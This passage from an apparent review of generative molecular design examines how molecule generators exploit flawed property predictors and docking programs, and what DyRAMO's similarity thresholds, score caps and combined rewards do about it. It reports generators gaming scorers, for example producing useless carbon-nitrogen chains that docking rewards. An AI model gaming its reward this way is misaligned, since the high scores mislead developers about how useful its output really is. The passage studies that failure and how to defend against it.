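The other task used a new target, ALDH1. From a curated set of 464 molecules, the team selected 173 that share a chemical core. They matched 128 of these into 64 pairs of similar molecules, either both active or both inactive, and split each pair between the two halves. The remaining 45 were the test set.

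When Langevin and colleagues ran the same three search methods on these tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimised score. They conclude that weak predictors caused most of the original gap, and that developers should check whether their predictors agree on high-scoring molecules before starting a search.

That is good advice, but the experiment changed two things at once. Renz and colleagues had started their searches from a random sample of ChEMBL, whereas Langevin and colleagues started from the set-aside molecules, which resemble the predictors' training data. This different starting point may also have reduced exploitation. Pairing similar molecules also made the two halves of the ALDH1 data nearly interchangeable, so the data control was a less independent check.

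The control predictors could miss obvious flaws in the designed molecules. On both tasks, the neural network produced molecules that no chemist would consider for a drug, with strings of repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, yet all three predictors gave them similar scores. Like a gold scorer, a control predictor can't reveal errors that it shares with the optimised one. These forests could share errors because they used the same fingerprint, learning method and source of data.

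### Paying only for familiar molecules

A developer can also keep the search within the region where the predictor is likely to be reliable, which chemists call its applicability domain. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, did this for three predictors at once. Their method, DyRAMO, gives a molecule no reward unless it is similar enough to a molecule in each predictor's training data.

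They measured similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which divides the number of fingerprint features that two molecules share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 36, the similarity is 36 / (40 + 50 − 36), or 0.67. Write sᵢ for a new molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in predictor i's training data, and ρᵢ for the threshold. The reward is

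(v₁^w₁ · v₂^w₂ · … · vₙ^wₙ)^(1/(w₁ + … + wₙ)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

Here vᵢ is the predicted value of property i, rescaled from 0 (least desirable) to 1 (most desirable), and wᵢ is the property's weight. The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which favours molecules with similar scores across properties. With equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

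Yoshizawa and colleagues designed molecules to block EGFR, a target of several cancer drugs. They used one predictor for activity against EGFR and two others that estimated how well a molecule resists breakdown by metabolism and how easily it crosses cell membranes.

### How DyRAMO chooses the thresholds

A high threshold keeps the search close to known molecules but may leave nothing to find, especially when the three predictors learned from different kinds of molecule. Nobody can tell in advance whether a set of thresholds is workable. DyRAMO therefore runs a complete design search for each set it tries and gives the set a score:

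(geometric mean of the thresholds' desirability) × (average reward of the best 10% of molecules).

The product is high only when both factors are reasonably high. Three thresholds with 80 possible values each give 512,000 combinations, so the program uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier results. After 10 random trials and 30 guided ones, the score reached about 0.38, while purely random trials stayed between 0 and 0.2. The chosen thresholds were 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for membrane permeability.

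These numbers are a compromise rather than a measured limit of reliability, since the procedure never checks how accurate a predictor is at a similarity of 0.43. The user decides how desirable each threshold is, and Yoshizawa and colleagues had set a stricter standard for activity than for the other two properties. When they gave activity priority in a separate test, the average threshold for activity rose from about 0.53 to 0.63.

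### Tree search instead of a trained policy

DyRAMO uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore strings that represent molecules, guided by a fixed neural network rather than a policy trained during the search. The network was trained beforehand on about 224,000 ChEMBL molecules. The search picks a promising partial string, adds a symbol that the network suggests and uses the network to complete the molecule. It then scores the molecule and uses the score to update its estimates for the choices that led there.

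Like best-of-n sampling, this can exploit a scorer without changing any model's weights. The results are therefore evidence about how to design the reward, but not about problems specific to training, such as an unstable critic or GRPO's standardisation.

### Results with and without the thresholds

With the thresholds, the predicted properties improved and the molecules stayed within all three domains. The examples that Yoshizawa and colleagues selected had a predicted pIC₅₀ above 8, meaning a concentration below 10 nanomolar should halve the target's activity. They also contained quinazoline, a ring structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors.

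Without the thresholds, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules differed greatly from the training data and from known EGFR inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. That is plausible, but their evidence is partly circular, because the thresholds guarantee that molecules resemble the training data. The team did not make and test molecules from either search.

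Rediscovering known drugs is a better test. When the team removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data and reran DyRAMO, it designed gefitinib, one of the removed drugs. In another run, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets, to reduce the overlap between domains. DyRAMO recovered some known inhibitors among these, with laboratory pIC₅₀ values of about 7 to 8.

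These molecules do work, so their high predicted scores were not merely prediction errors. But DyRAMO could reward gefitinib only because similar molecules remained in the training data. The generator was also trained on ChEMBL, which may have included the drug or similar molecules. The test shows that the method can find good molecules similar to known ones, and the thresholds direct its search toward such molecules.

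### Why a cap can't do the same job

A cap on the score limits the reward for a suspicious molecule, while DyRAMO uses similarity thresholds to determine whether the score is reliable enough to use at all. The next table compares the two methods on four invented molecules, using the thresholds from the EGFR search. It lists each molecule's similarity to the training data for activity, stability and permeability, in that order.

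| Molecule | Similarities | Combined score | Cap at 0.70 | DyRAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative of a known drug | 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Better relative | 0.70, 0.58, 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Strange molecule, wrongly scored | 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| New kind of drug, rightly scored | 0.50, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |

The cap makes all four equally rewarding. DyRAMO ranks the strange molecule below both relatives. No function of the score alone could do this without also reordering correctly scored molecules, but DyRAMO can because it uses information from outside the score, as a length penalty does for chatbots. Dai and colleagues used a similar idea when they gave the lowest possible value to tokens that were implausible under their scorer's training data.

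In *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures*, Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) gave their policy a reward of 1 if every predicted property passed its threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold for activity was 0.5, so a strange molecule with a mistaken activity score of 0.95 could earn the full reward. For a pair of targets linked to Alzheimer's disease, 100% of the designed molecules passed, but they checked this with the same predictors they had used to compute the reward.

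Jin and colleagues recognised that their molecules might score well because of flaws in the predictors. They guarded against this mainly by building each molecule around pieces of known active ones. Their designs for one target scored 6.9 on a measure of distance from known active molecules, compared with 28.6 for REINVENT, an older reinforcement learning method. For designs meant to act on both targets, the scores were 25.5 and 36.8, so the protection was weaker on the harder task.

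### The cost in novelty

DyRAMO also gives no reward to the new kind of drug in the last row of the table. Jin and colleagues count a molecule as novel if its similarity to the closest known active molecule is below 0.4. With DyRAMO's activity threshold at 0.66, such a molecule can earn a reward only if it closely resembles a known inactive one. Yoshizawa and colleagues report that the method still produced enough new molecules, some of them in parts of chemical space that the training data did not cover. These molecules were new in the sense of being absent from the data, which is a much weaker standard than the one Jin and colleagues use.

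Adding predictors tends to shrink the region the program can search reliably, because a molecule has to be familiar to all of them. In a test with 13 properties, the program could choose only thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and it mostly chose low ones. A developer with that many requirements has to accept less reliable predictions or search a very small region.

Even inside the domain, the predictors can be badly wrong. Chemists call a pair of very similar molecules with very different activity an "activity cliff". A search that maximises predicted activity could choose the less active molecule of such a pair, and the similarity threshold would let it through. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest excluding molecules that are likely to form a cliff with a training molecule, but current methods can't identify these reliably. A cap might help, since it would limit what the search gains from errors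 that the thresholds miss.

Running new experiments avoids this trade-off, because each result extends the range of molecules for which the predictor has data. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) recommends repeated cycles in which chemists make and test some of the proposed molecules, then retrain the predictor on the results. The paper argues that the main attraction of generative design, its ability to propose unfamiliar molecules, also leads it to molecules for which predictors are unreliable.

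### Exploiting a docking simulator

Yoshizawa and colleagues also suggest using physical simulation to reduce dependence on training data. One common type is docking, in which a program fits a molecule into a model of the target protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. An agent can exploit a docking program's errors just as it can exploit those of the other predictors, even though the program is not a learned scorer in the same sense.

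Ghugare and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network to design molecules with good docking scores for five proteins. The simplest network got unusually high scores by producing long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms, which the docking program rewarded even though they were chemically trivial and useless as drugs. A developer who compared only the scores would have chosen this network as the best.

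The team then multiplied the docking score by two other measures:

reward = (−docking score / 20) × QED × (10 − SA) / 9.

A more negative docking score is better. QED estimates how much a molecule resembles existing drugs, from 0 to 1, and SA estimates how hard it is to make, from 1 for easy to 10 for very hard. Suppose a long chain has a docking score of −16, a QED of 0.1 and an SA of 4, while a more ordinary molecule has a docking score of −10, a QED of 0.7 and an SA of 3. The chain gets a higher reward than the ordinary molecule if only docking counts (0.80 against 0.50), but a lower one under the full formula (0.05 against 0.27).

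Agents found it much harder to score well on the new reward. They initially gained little over the pretrained model but made considerable progress with ten times as many attempts. QED and SA are also rough estimates, so a molecule that looks like a drug and is easy to make can still earn a high reward from a mistaken docking score.

Later work found the same weakness in other programs. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a search for molecules that dock well with the protein ClpP. The resulting molecules had good docking scores but were heavy and greasy, with low QED, a measure of drug-likeness. The best molecules from three earlier methods had QED values of about 0.22 to 0.32. The new search was a single run meant only to show how easily a program can exploit docking.

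Van den Broek and colleagues consider more accurate simulations too slow to score every molecule during a search, so they suggest using them as a final filter before chemists make anything. Such a filter can reject exploits, but if the search has found only exploits, there will be no molecules left to make.

### Few tests on real compounds

Renz, Langevin, Jin, Ghugare, Yoshizawa and their colleagues all evaluated their designs by computer, without making the new molecules and measuring their activity. The laboratory values in the DyRAMO study are for known inhibitors that the program rediscovered. Other groups have made and tested molecules from the same generator, but those experiments predate DyRAMO's thresholds, so they can't show whether the thresholds help.

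This leaves the dispute between Renz and Langevin partly unresolved. Chemists could test it directly by taking molecules with equally high optimised scores but either high or low control scores, and measuring how many of each are active. If the controls are useful, more of the molecules with high control scores should be active. Chemists could compare DyRAMO's molecules with those from an unrestricted search in the same way, although they might be unable to make many of the molecules from the unrestricted search.

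Progress since these studies has not removed the problem. In 2025, van den Broek and colleagues found that generative design had not yet shown clear and consistent value in real drug projects. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists maximising a stand-in score that does not reflect the real biological goal as one of generative design's persistent failures.
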